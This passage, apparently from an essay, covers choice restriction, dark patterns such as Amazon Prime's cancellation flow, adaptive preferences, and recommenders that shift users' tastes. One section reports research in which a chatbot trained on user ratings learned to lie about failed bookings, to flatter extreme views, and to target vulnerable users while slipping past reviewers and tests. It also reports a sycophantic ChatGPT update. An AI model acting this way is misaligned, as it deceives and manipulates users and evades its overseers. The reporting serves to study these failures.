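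Promises made under outright threat raise a different problem. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free a prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Both would gain if the prisoner could make a binding promise to stay silent. According to *Promising Under Duress* (Saprai, 2019), the dominant view is that a coerced promise gives the kidnapper no rights and the prisoner no new reason to do anything. Seana Shiffrin agrees about the kidnapper's rights, but thinks that a promise can alter the prisoner's moral position if the prisoner proposed it. If such promises never bind, some prisoners lose a way to get free, but if they do bind, kidnapping becomes safer for kidnappers.

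People are sometimes safer when they can't make themselves predictable. Under a secret ballot, voters can't prove how they voted, so a promise to vote a certain way is useless and nobody can check whether a bribe or a threat worked. Schelling notes that this is a nuisance to anyone who wants to sell their vote but protects anyone who fears coercion.

Some people bind themselves without realising it. Hardly anyone reads the terms of an online service before clicking "agree". If a free trial turns into a paid subscription unless the customer cancels within 30 days, the company can predict that many customers will forget and pay, but those customers never decided to give up the option of leaving for free. Schelling's buyer, by contrast, gained from the bet by understanding it and making sure that the seller did too. Standard terms save everyone the trouble of negotiating, and customers can reasonably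 skip reading them if they contain what most customers would expect. But that doesn't justify a term that customers would have refused if they had noticed it.

Even a commitment that someone freely chose and fully understood may bind a person who has since changed. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years and plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Normally, a person who received a promise can release the other from it, but if he asks years later, she may feel that the man she promised no longer exists and so cannot release her.

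The case for commitment devices usually depends on the earlier plan being the better one. This is plausible when the later wish is a passing temptation, but less so when someone has thought again and changed their mind. In the trial by Ashraf and colleagues, 110 accounts reached the date the client had chosen within the first year, and clients left the money in 109 of them. They may have been glad of the lock, but many of the accounts probably held too little to be worth withdrawing. The bank allowed early withdrawals for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, but not for clients who had simply come to want something else.

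## Removing or burdening options

The savers in the Philippines asked for the locks on their accounts. A company, an employer or a government can also restrict what people do without asking them. The people affected still want the same things, but they are less able to act on those wants, and their behaviour often becomes easier to forecast.

### Four ways to restrict a choice

Suppose an office canteen serves four dishes. Of every 100 customers, 40 take curry, 30 pasta, 20 soup and 10 salad. Curry is the most profitable dish, so the manager wants to sell more of it. The manager could remove another dish, raise its price, hide it, or make curry the default that few people change.

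| What the manager does | Share who eat curry | Entropy | Who is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 1.85 bits | – |
| Stops serving soup | 50% | 1.41 bits | People who used to eat soup |
| Adds $1 to the price of soup, and half the soup eaters switch | 45% | 1.73 bits | Anyone who reads the prices |
| Takes soup off the menu board but serves it on request | 40% of regulars, 50% of newcomers | 1.85 and 1.41 bits | People who remember the soup |
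| Orders curry for everyone unless they fill in a form, and 60% never do | 76% | 1.15 bits | Everyone sees the curry, but some don't know about the form |

The table assumes that people who give up soup choose among the other dishes in the same proportions as everyone else. The default has the largest effect here, although every dish is still available. The 60% is invented, but real defaults can have effects just as large. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new staff in its pension plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar staff who had to sign up. Most of those enrolled automatically also kept the default contribution of 3% of pay, including some who would probably have saved more if they had chosen for themselves.

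Removing an option doesn't always make people more predictable. If 85% of customers ate curry and 5% ate each of the three other dishes, taking away the curry would raise the entropy of their choices from 0.85 to about 1.58 bits, assuming the curry eaters split evenly among the rest. Removing the alternatives to a favourite is what makes choices easier to predict. Removing an option can also be a serious loss without changing recorded behaviour. For example, locking a fire exit that nobody uses doesn't change the record of how people go home.

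People also notice some burdens more easily than others. A customer can see that soup has gone up by a dollar, but someone who abandons a long form may blame their own impatience.

### Counting what people lose

The simplest measure of a loss is the number of options that have gone. In 1990 the economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu worked out what this way of measuring freedom of choice assumes. They proposed three conditions for comparing menus:

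1. All menus with a single option give equal freedom.
2. A menu of two options gives more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which of them gives more freedom.

They proved that only one ranking meets all three conditions, the one that counts options. Curry alone and pasta alone give equal freedom, so adding soup to each makes curry and soup equal to pasta and soup. Soup alone and salad alone are also equal, so adding pasta to each makes pasta and soup equal to pasta and salad. Every menu of two dishes therefore ranks the same, and repeating these steps shows that only the number of dishes matters.

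Pattanaik and Xu recognised that the third condition causes the trouble. A menu with only curry gives as much freedom as one with only soup in a white bowl. If soup in a blue bowl is added to both menus, a choice between curry and soup counts as equal to a choice between two bowls of the same soup. A manager could replace the pasta with a second curry and use this rule to claim that customers had lost nothing. Grouping similar options before counting them helps, but someone has to decide which differences matter, and a vegetarian would group the dishes differently from a meat eater. Amartya Sen also objected that when options are simply counted, three that a person finds awful rank as highly as three they find excellent.

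Another approach measures the loss as the amount each person would have paid to avoid the change. When soup goes up by $1, the ten customers who still buy it lose $1 each. The ten who switch lose at most $1 each, because otherwise they would have paid the higher price. The total loss is between $10 and $20. Removing the soup causes a larger loss, because customers who would have paid up to $5 extra for it lose $5 each. This method accounts for both similarity and cost, but it gives more weight to people with more money, and people can't say what they would pay for an option they have never heard of. A related measure for recommender systems, called barrier to exit, estimates the effort a user needs to get away from a category of content.

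### Empowerment

Empowerment, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, describes how far a person's actions can affect what happens next. It starts from the information that actions carry about outcomes:

information = entropy of the outcome − entropy of the outcome once the action is known

Empowerment is the highest value this can take over all the ways a person might divide their choices among the available actions. Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity.

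If four actions reliably lead to four different outcomes, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If two of the actions lead to the same outcome, empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, because actions with the same outcome count only once.

An action adds less empowerment when it is unreliable. Suppose a subscriber can either keep a subscription or try to cancel it. If cancelling always works, the subscriber has 1 bit of empowerment. If it fails half the time, the formula gives its highest value when the subscriber tries to cancel 40% of the time. The subscription then ends 20% of the time, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.72 bits. Knowing the action still leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the outcome in the 40% of cases where the subscriber tries to cancel, or 0.40 bits on average. Subtracting this from 0.72 gives only 0.32 bits of empowerment, although the subscriber still has two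 options.

The result also depends on how far ahead one looks. If cancelling takes six clicks and always works, the subscriber's empowerment is zero over five clicks and one bit over six. By this measure, a perfectly patient subscriber loses nothing from the extra clicks in the long run. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) points out that standard empowerment ignores the limits on people's reasoning, whether they reach their goals, and how to combine the results for several people. The paper proposes an objective for AI systems that accounts for those limits and shares power fairly among people and over time. The system would need a model of how people behave given their goals, so measuring their freedom would rely on predicting their behaviour.

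Some researchers train AI assistants to increase people's empowerment, because the assistant can then be useful without working out what someone wants. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) explains this appeal and describes how helping one person can disempower someone else. For example, a robot that holds a lift for one resident leaves another waiting.

Recent assistants usually aim for approximations of "effective empowerment", which uses the person's actual mix of actions instead of the best possible one. A driver who always takes the same road has an effective empowerment of zero even if every road is open, because it can't exceed the entropy of the driver's actions, which is zero here. Such an assistant could raise its score by getting a contented driver to vary their route. This incentive is roughly the opposite of a predictor's, but it could still lead the assistant to push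 people into changes they don't want.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) uses predictability to help programmers. Its assistant writes only the code that a language model can easily predict and leaves the rest to them. It adds words as long as their combined probability stays above a threshold. If the next four words have probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95% and 40%, the combined probability after each word is 99%, 96%, 91% and 36%, so with a threshold of 80% the assistant stops after three. The programmer skips the routine parts and makes the important design decisions. This works less well for someone who wants to do a routine part in an unusual way, because the assistant will write the usual version.

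### Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sued Amazon in June 2023 over Prime, a subscription that includes faster delivery and streaming video. Amazon offered Prime to shoppers while they were paying for something else. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington describes one version of the offer page, on which an orange button reading "Get FREE Same-Day Delivery" enrolled the shopper. The only other way to continue was a link reading "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". Shoppers who clicked the button joined Prime even if they then abandoned the purchase, and a free trial became a paid subscription unless they cancelled it.

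Amazon's name for the cancellation process was Iliad. According to the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), a customer using a computer had to take at least six steps:

1. Open the account menu and choose "Prime Membership", the eleventh option in the third column.
2. Click "Manage Membership".
3. Click "End Membership", which only opened the cancellation pages.
4. Click "Continue to Cancel" on a page about the benefits the customer had used.
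5. Click "Continue to Cancel" again on a page offering other payment plans and discounts.
6. Click "End Now", the last of five choices on the final page.

Most of the other buttons and links took customers out of the process without cancelling the subscription. Until October 2022, American customers saw a button at the fourth step with a label such as "Cancel My Benefits", which didn't cancel anything. Amazon had already relabelled the button elsewhere in 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns. Cancelling on a phone took at least eight clicks, while joining took one or two.

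Amazon used all four operations. The extra pages made cancelling take more effort, the menu partly hid the option to cancel, and renewal was the default. People who had joined through Amazon's television devices couldn't cancel on those devices.

The FTC alleged that Amazon judged Iliad by how many cancellations it prevented. The court cites an internal document that gave the project's goal as keeping more of the members who tried to cancel. Many customers who started cancelling but didn't finish used no Prime benefits for the next 90 days, so the pages probably hadn't convinced them that Prime was worth having. The FTC also quoted a draft memo saying that Amazon had decided against "clarifying" the enrolment process because this would cause a "shock" to business performance.

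Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime* mentions internal documents obtained by Insider that show cancellations fell by 14% after Amazon introduced Iliad. This is weaker evidence, because a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, such as improvements to Prime itself.

Amazon presented research showing that customers could find, understand and complete the cancellation process, and that other subscription services used similar ones. It also said that customers could cancel by phone, email or online chat, or through a help page. The FTC replied that customers very rarely used these methods.

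On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting customers' billing details before telling them all the terms of Prime. He left a jury to decide whether customers had given informed consent and whether cancelling was "simple", since reasonable jurors could side with either party. Amazon and the FTC settled eight days later, so no jury decided whether the six-click cancellation process was simple.

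Under the court's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction* (2025), Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and put $1.5 billion into a fund for refunds, without admitting or denying most of the allegations. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million consumers. An Amazon spokesman said the company had "always followed the law" and worked hard to make joining and cancelling simple, according to PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*.

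Customers who had joined through the disputed pages and used Prime benefits no more than three times in any 12 months received automatic refunds of up to $51. This rule effectively treats rare use of Prime as a sign that the customer hadn't wanted it. Fox Business' *Amazon Prime settlement* reports that people who had used it slightly more had until 27 July 2026 to file a claim, with payments expected late in the year. Any money left in the fund goes back to Amazon.

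The order also requires Amazon to provide a clear button for declining Prime and to let customers cancel the same way they joined. Cancelling must not be difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming. Amazon had already cut the cancellation process from three pages to two in early 2023, under pressure from regulators.

### Experiments on dark patterns

Designers call interfaces like these dark patterns, which steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The Prime case can't show exactly how much difference each design made, because there is no public experiment in which Amazon randomly assigned customers to them. The legal scholar Lior Strahilevitz and his colleague Jamie Luguri ran such an experiment, offering people a plan to protect them from data and identity theft and telling them only afterwards that the offer wasn't real. Strahilevitz (2022) presented the results to California's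 privacy regulator.

| Group | Accepted the plan | Accepted, if people who dropped out count as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| No dark patterns | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

The aggressive version almost quadrupled acceptance of the plan. In that group, only people who refused the plan were noticeably angrier. CBS News reported that many buyers didn't realise they had bought anything. A company that relied on complaints to detect the problem would have missed most of it.

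The entropy of the choice rose from 0.50 bits in the first group to 0.98 bits in the last, so the aggressive design made each person's answer harder to guess. This happened because a seller who wants people to say yes has to make those who would almost certainly refuse less predictable before they will reliably accept. Falling entropy is therefore not a dependable sign that a company has burdened people's options.

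In *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (2025), Zac, Huang and colleagues tested three dark patterns on an invented trading website where people could buy a financial product. One shamed people for refusing, another made the seller's preferred button stand out, and the third made it hard to back out. Luguri and Strahilevitz had found that less educated people were more susceptible, but Zac and colleagues found strong effects in every group and only weak evidence that income, education or age made much difference. The patterns worked less well when people had to enter payment details afterwards, so the same designs can work better for companies that already store those details, such as Amazon.

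Studies of website cookie requests have had mixed results. Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) gave people a browser extension that randomly changed the requests they saw. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns. Hiding the choices behind an extra click raised acceptance the most, while changes in appearance alone had smaller effects.

*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) found that defaults, appearance and hiding the option to refuse behind a "Manage options" button had no substantial effect on consent. But people agreed to 93.8% of requests overall, which left little room for any design to raise agreement, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out large effects. People who saw the hidden option reported slightly more control over their data, so self-reports are a poor measure of how much control people have.

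### The defence of nudging

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended the deliberate arrangement of choices in their 2008 book *Nudge*. They argued that some arrangement is unavoidable. A canteen has to put some dish first, and people take more of whatever comes first, so the manager may as well choose an order that customers would be glad of. They defined a nudge as an arrangement that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or greatly changing financial incentives, and that is easy and cheap to avoid. They also thought officials should use only nudges they would be willing to defend in public.

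The unavoidability argument works for the canteen and for the pension plan, where new staff have to start either enrolled or not. It is much weaker for Prime. Amazon needed some way for customers to cancel, but the process didn't have to take six clicks, as the shorter version showed. Thaler and Sunstein would agree, since Prime's cancellation process was not easy to avoid. Thaler later used the word "sludge" for paperwork and obstacles that stop people getting what they want.

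The requirement that leaving be easy can be hard to apply. Cancelling a subscription in six clicks might take two minutes and save $14.99 a month, which seems worth the effort. But if many people who start to cancel don't finish, either cancelling must be harder than the designer estimated or reading the pages must have changed their minds. The first explanation is more likely if those who stay rarely use the service. An easy exit also doesn't help people who don't know they have joined.

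The pension default relies on the same inertia as Prime's renewals. Zac and colleagues separate dark patterns from benign nudges by asking what the design is for and who mainly benefits, and admit that this takes judgement. Staff who would have saved more than 3% may have lost out under a default meant to help them. Easy exit also protects people only if they have a worthwhile alternative, which is why the philosopher Joseph Raz held that an autonomous life needs an adequate range of options.

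### Restrictions that people ask for

In Great Britain, a free service called GAMSTOP lets people bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years. They can't lift the bar early, so returning to those sites is far harder than cancelling Prime was. But they know what they are giving up, and they signed up because of that difficulty. Gambling companies lose customers through the service, whereas Amazon kept the fees of people who failed to cancel. The bar makes people's dealings with licensed companies predictable, but they can still gamble on unlicensed sites.

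## Changing what people want

People who bar themselves through GAMSTOP usually still want to gamble, but the bar makes it harder. Someone's behaviour can also narrow while every option stays open, because they stop wanting most of the options. The viewer whose feed now holds one kind of clip could still find cookery, news and comedy with a quick search, but no longer looks for them.

### Freedom by wanting less

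In 1958 the philosopher Isaiah Berlin described political liberty as the area within which people can do what they want. He later admitted, in an introduction quoted in Mises Daily's *Isaiah Berlin on Negative Freedom*, that on this view "I could increase freedom as effectively by eliminating desires as by satisfying them". Under that definition, a government that banned foreign travel could make its citizens free again by conditioning them to prefer staying at home. In 1969 Berlin changed the definition to the area within which people can act unobstructed by others.

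The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* gives the example of a contented slave, who can do everything they want but is plainly not free. Some philosophers accept the odd conclusion that shedding desires makes people free, as Stoics and Buddhist sages taught. Berlin compared this to curing a wounded leg by cutting it off.

By Berlin's new definition, the slave is unfree because their master can still stop them from leaving. The definition doesn't help with the viewer, because nobody obstructs a person who has lost interest in the news. By this definition, the viewer is as free as before, whatever caused the loss of interest.

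### Sour grapes

In *Sour grapes* (1982), the philosopher Jon Elster asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants depend on what people can get. In the fable the title refers to, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. If only wants matter, keeping the grapes from the fox does it no harm. But the fox stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them. Elster called wants that adjust in this way adaptive preferences.

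LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, sets out the debate that followed. Elster thought the adjustment was unconscious and relieved the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A Stoic who deliberately learns to want less therefore differs from the fox. Amartya Sen pointed out that people who are hungry, ill and homeless can report being happy if they have learned to have "realistic" desires. He concluded that happiness is a poor measure of how well someone's life is going.

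Serene Khader thinks a definition must also refer to what is good for people. She calls a preference adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and probably wouldn't have formed in better conditions. This fits someone who has come to accept going hungry, but hardly fits the viewer, who can flourish while watching football clips. Elster's account doesn't quite fit the viewer either, because the fox's wants changed after the grapes were out of reach, whereas the viewer's changed while all the options were still available.

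Researchers disagree about how common adaptive preferences are. Tania Burchardt studied people born in Britain in 1970 and found that past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds who could stay in full-time education did so. David Clark thinks the evidence gives only limited support to adaptation. Khader warns that outsiders can mistake a practical obstacle for a psychological one, or miss that someone is giving up one good thing for another. For example, a 16-year-old who leaves school may want to study but need the wages.

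### What a count of options misses

The viewer in the earlier example once liked four kinds of video equally, but now picks football 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time. All four are still one click away. The money and satisfaction figures below are invented.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of video available | 4 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| What the viewer would pay each month to keep the other three kinds | $6 | $0.50 |
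| Satisfaction with a feed of football alone, out of 10 | 4 | 9 |
| Entropy of the viewer's choices | 2 bits | 0.85 bits |

The first two measures don't change, because they describe what the viewer could do. The money measure is misleading here. If the company had removed the other three kinds of video at the start, the viewer would have lost $6 a month. If it changes the viewer's tastes first and removes those videos afterwards, the recorded loss is 50 cents.

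The viewer may sincerely report being very satisfied, but a survey can reach them only after the change, when they like football and get plenty of it. The entropy of their behaviour falls, but it would fall just as far if they had come to love football without any help.

### Estimating a recommender's effect in advance

Russell argued that a feed can earn more by making its users more predictable. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues add that some tastes are easier to serve because there is more material for them. A system trained to maximise clicks over several months can exploit this without any concept of preference, just by learning that showing certain videos now tends to bring more clicks later.

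The paper proposes checking for such effects before a company releases a recommender. The method has four steps:

1. Learn how preferences move. A neural network reads which videos each user saw and chose, and estimates what the user will like next. A fixed rule turns this estimate into a predicted choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions match the real choices.
2. Simulate the new recommender. It offers a list, the model of the user picks a video, and both go into the user's history. Repeating this for many simulated users shows where their preferences would drift.
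3. Compare the drift with a baseline. One baseline is what users liked at the start. Another is what they would have come to like if they had seen videos picked at random, which the paper calls natural preference shifts.
4. Penalise departures from the baselines. The recommender earns credit for how much users like their videos at the time, but also for how much they would have liked the same videos under each baseline.

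Suppose that, after months with one feed, a viewer rates its videos 9. They would have rated the same videos 3 at the start, and 4 after months of random videos. The penalised version adds the three ratings, so this feed scores 16. A second feed gets ratings of 7, 6 and 6, for a total of 19. A company that counted only current engagement would choose the first feed, while one that used the penalised version would choose the second.

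The paper tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers could look up. It compared recommenders that considered only the next choice with others that planned ahead.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by random-feed preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
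| Next choice only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty produced the most engagement, but with videos that users would originally have considered slightly worse than nothing. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement from the penalty as slight. The penalised recommender produced about 30% less engagement than the unpenalised one that planned ahead, which a company funded by advertising might consider a significant loss, but only about 8% less than the unpenalised one that didn't plan ahead.

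The researchers designed the simulation so that recommenders would gain by moving users towards certain tastes, because users with those tastes chose less randomly. The chance of picking a video was proportional to exp(β × liking), with β ranging from about 1 in one region of tastes to 4 in another. If two videos have liking scores of 2 and 1, a user with a β of 1 picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time, and a user with a β of 4 picks it 98% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the method can detect and reduce a shift towards predictability when recommenders gain from causing one, but it can't show how often real recommenders do.

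A company would also have to rely on the learned model of its users, since it can't look up their true preferences. When the researchers did this, the model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so it badly underestimated the problem.

### Whose preferences should count

Anyone designing a penalty of this kind has to decide which of a person's changing preferences deserve weight. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines that choice. Researchers usually model an AI system's task with a single reward function, which gives each action a fixed value. The paper instead models the person as having several possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person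 from one to another.

In one example, a system decides each day whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob starts out normal, becomes a believer if the system shows them, and goes back to normal if it stops. He rates being shown them at −100 when he is normal and +100 when he is a believer. A day without them is worth zero to him in either state.

| Whose rating counts | Five days with conspiracy theories | Five days without | What the system does |
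|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | −500 | 0 | Leaves him alone |
| Bob on each day | −100 + 400 = 300 | 0 | Makes him a believer |
| Bob at the end | 500 | 0 | Makes him a believer |

Recommenders trained on long-run clicks come closest to the second row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished replies, which is more like the third row. People give their ratings after reading the replies, which may already have flattered or misled them.

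Using Bob's initial preferences looks safest only because he did not believe the theories at the start. If he already believes them when the system learns what he wants, it will keep him believing them, and it will convert him back if he gives them up on his own. Using initial preferences also doesn't prevent a system from changing people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition talks him into becoming a poet and then keeps him one, even though he is miserable.

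The paper compares eight rules, and each has a similar flaw. A system that looks only one step ahead can't plan a long campaign of persuasion, but it will still serve clickbait, which gets a click now and loses the user's trust later. The most cautious rule lets the system act only if every possible version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. In Bob's case, that means the system must do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that there is no general solution, though they point out that people manage to help each other acceptably without one.

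### Chatbots trained on users' approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports what happens when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. It talked about personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics with users played by another language model, which also rated the replies. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely. The researchers used about 128,000 different openings for the conversations.

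Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users to act on destructive wishes, told them that failed bookings had gone through, and left out the drawbacks of risky decisions. It also agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme.

In the conversations about personal problems, the researchers then had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues in their background and behaved well with nearly everyone else. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language also showed no difference from the original model.

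The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on the tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Other models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful with this training.

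The simulated users had no lasting tastes for the chatbot to change. In most conversations it exploited wishes that users already had, but in conversations about risky decisions it made them more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues did not study real users, but they cite a study by Wen and others in which models trained on human approval learned to mislead real evaluators.

A real case followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people too much. The company said that changes to its training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. So ratings from real users can push a chatbot in the direction the simulations suggested, although this case doesn't show whether what users wanted changed.

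### Do real recommenders change tastes?

The most direct evidence that recommendations can affect preferences comes from laboratory experiments. In experiments published in 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues showed people television programmes along with a rating that supposedly predicted how much they would like them. People's own ratings moved towards the displayed one. But they gave their ratings immediately after watching, so the effect may not have lasted.

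*Ranking for engagement*, by Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, models a loop in which users' reactions determine what a platform displays prominently, which in turn affects how users behave. Using surveys from Italy and the United States, it finds that a 2018 change at Facebook, which gave more weight to certain kinds of engagement, contributed to more extreme views and more hostility between political camps. This gives some support to Russell's worry about extremism, but greater hostility doesn't imply that people want a narrower range of things.

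A sceptic would say that people's tastes are fairly stable and recommender systems just get better at finding them. Suppose a viewer has always preferred football. A new feed shows four kinds of video equally often, and the viewer watches whatever comes up, so football makes up a quarter of their viewing. A year later, the feed has learned their preference, and football makes up 85%. The viewing record would look the same if the viewer's tastes had changed. To check whether they had, a researcher could offer the viewer the same choice between the four kinds at the beginning and end of the year. A viewer with stable tastes would choose football equally often both times.

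The newest large experiment fits the sceptical reading quite well. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) studied 8.5 million Netflix users and found that better recommendations moved viewing from a few huge hits to a larger number of moderately popular titles. People also watched more and relied more on the recommendations. According to the paper, tastes differ, but a weaker system recommends hits because it can't learn enough about each person from limited data.

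However, viewing can spread over more titles while each individual watches a narrower range. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) describes an earlier experiment at Spotify in which personalised recommendations increased podcast streaming by 28.90% but made each user's listening more uniform. The results from both companies cover what people consumed while the recommendations were running, but changed tastes would show up in what people chose after the recommendations stopped.

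Overall, the case that recommenders have an incentive to change tastes is much stronger than the case that they have done so.

### Tastes that never develop

A recommender could also narrow what people want without changing their existing tastes. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes an economic model, published in 2026, in which people need time to learn to like things. In the model, a listener's enjoyment of an unfamiliar style rises with exposure, then falls as they get sick of it.

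Suppose a listener's usual music gives them 5 points of enjoyment, while a new genre gives 2 at first, 8 after 20 hearings and 3 after 200. A platform that plays them the new genre five times will see a poor response and drop it. Its forecast that the listener wouldn't enjoy the genre this month was correct, but the listener never hears the genre often enough to get 8 points of enjoyment from it. Knight's example is hip-hop, which began at parties in the Bronx in 1973 and took about two decades to become the best-selling music in America, whereas platforms usually run their tests for weeks or months.

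Looking further ahead would solve only part of the problem. A platform may also treat engagement as a sign of fixed quality, without accounting for how its own recommendations made the music familiar. It then plays a favourite until the listener is bored, and correctly predicts the boredom. Knight calls this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the predictions stay accurate only while the platform behaves the same way. Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, describes a version in which the platform switches between an overplayed good song and a mediocre one, and never gets evidence that a rest would make the good one enjoyable again.

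In the model, a moderate amount of error leaves listeners better off, because mistakes expose them to new styles and give them a break from old favourites. Too much error makes things worse, because the recommendations stop being useful. Knight ran 1,000 simulated trials but used no human participants, so we don't know how much error would help real listeners.

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) reaches a related conclusion with a different model. In this model, consumers learn from the gap between how much they expected to enjoy a product and how much they did. What they learn about one product also changes their expectations of similar ones, so if a provider offers only similar products, they learn less from each new one. Someone who has seen ten thrillers has a good idea of whether they like the genre, but still knows very little about whether they would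 like opera.

This kind of narrowing is hard to notice because the listener still likes everything they liked last year and has lost only what they would have come to like. A better safeguard would be to compare the listener with people who got random recommendations, since some of them would have heard enough of the new genre to start liking it. Keeping people close to their initial preferences wouldn't help, because the listener disliked the genre at first.

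### Teachers and friends

Teachers often change what people want. A pupil who finds poetry dull in September may be reading it for pleasure by June. If the pupil rates the first lesson at −100 and every later one at +100, the numbers are the same as Bob's. A tutor that deferred to the pupil's initial preferences would never teach poetry. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their framework, noting that the influence can look desirable when a different story is attached to the same mathematics. They add that changing people is often the whole purpose of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot.

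So a change in what someone wants can't be wrong in itself. Whether the person objected beforehand or approved afterwards doesn't settle the matter either, since both could be true of Bob and of the pupil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Christman looks at how the desire formed. In his view, a woman who follows her community's strict religious rules is free if she knew of other reasonable ways to live and weighed them up, but not if her desire to conform came from indoctrination or deceit.

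That is a demanding standard for ordinary life. Children pick up their first tastes before they can weigh up anything, and hardly anyone considers the alternatives before coming to like a friend's favourite band. Knight mentions the friend who insists that you watch a film you would never have chosen. You can usually tell what the friend is trying to do, and you can refuse or insist on a film of your own next time.

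## How being told of a prediction changes behaviour

When a friend tells someone "you'll never finish that book", the remark may affect whether they finish it, even though it hasn't hidden the book or changed what they like to read. Some people will give up because the friend seems to know them well, and others will finish the book to prove the friend wrong.

### Prophecies that make themselves true

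In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) imagined a rumour that a healthy bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, and the bank fails. Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that makes people act in ways that make it come true. According to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), he mainly applied the idea to racial discrimination. For example, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of unions because Black workers supposedly broke strikes, and some of the excluded workers then took strikers' jobs because they could get few others.

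A forecast that Merton's bank will fail would come true if everyone believed it, and so would a forecast that it will survive. A forecaster who correctly predicted the failure could therefore have been just as correct by predicting survival.

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a process he called a looping effect. Experts classify people, the people change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. For example, patients who learn how people with their diagnosis are expected to behave may start to behave that way.

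### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this idea a mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank charges a high interest rate to an applicant who seems likely to default, and the high rate makes default more likely. The bank's staff may notice only that the model has become less accurate, and retrain it on newer data. If retraining eventually stops changing the model, it is at a stable point, where it is the best available model for the data that result from its use.

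Suppose 4% of a bank's borrowers would default at its lowest interest rate. The bank raises the rate in line with the risk it predicts, and each extra percentage point of predicted risk raises the default rate by half a percentage point. The bank first predicts 4%, and each time it retrains, it predicts the default rate it last observed. The final column gives the expected Brier penalty, the squared-error score described earlier. Lower is better.

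| Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (first model) | 6% | 0.057 |
| 6% | 7% | 0.065 |
| 7% | 7.5% | 0.069 |
| 8% (stable point) | 8% | 0.074 |

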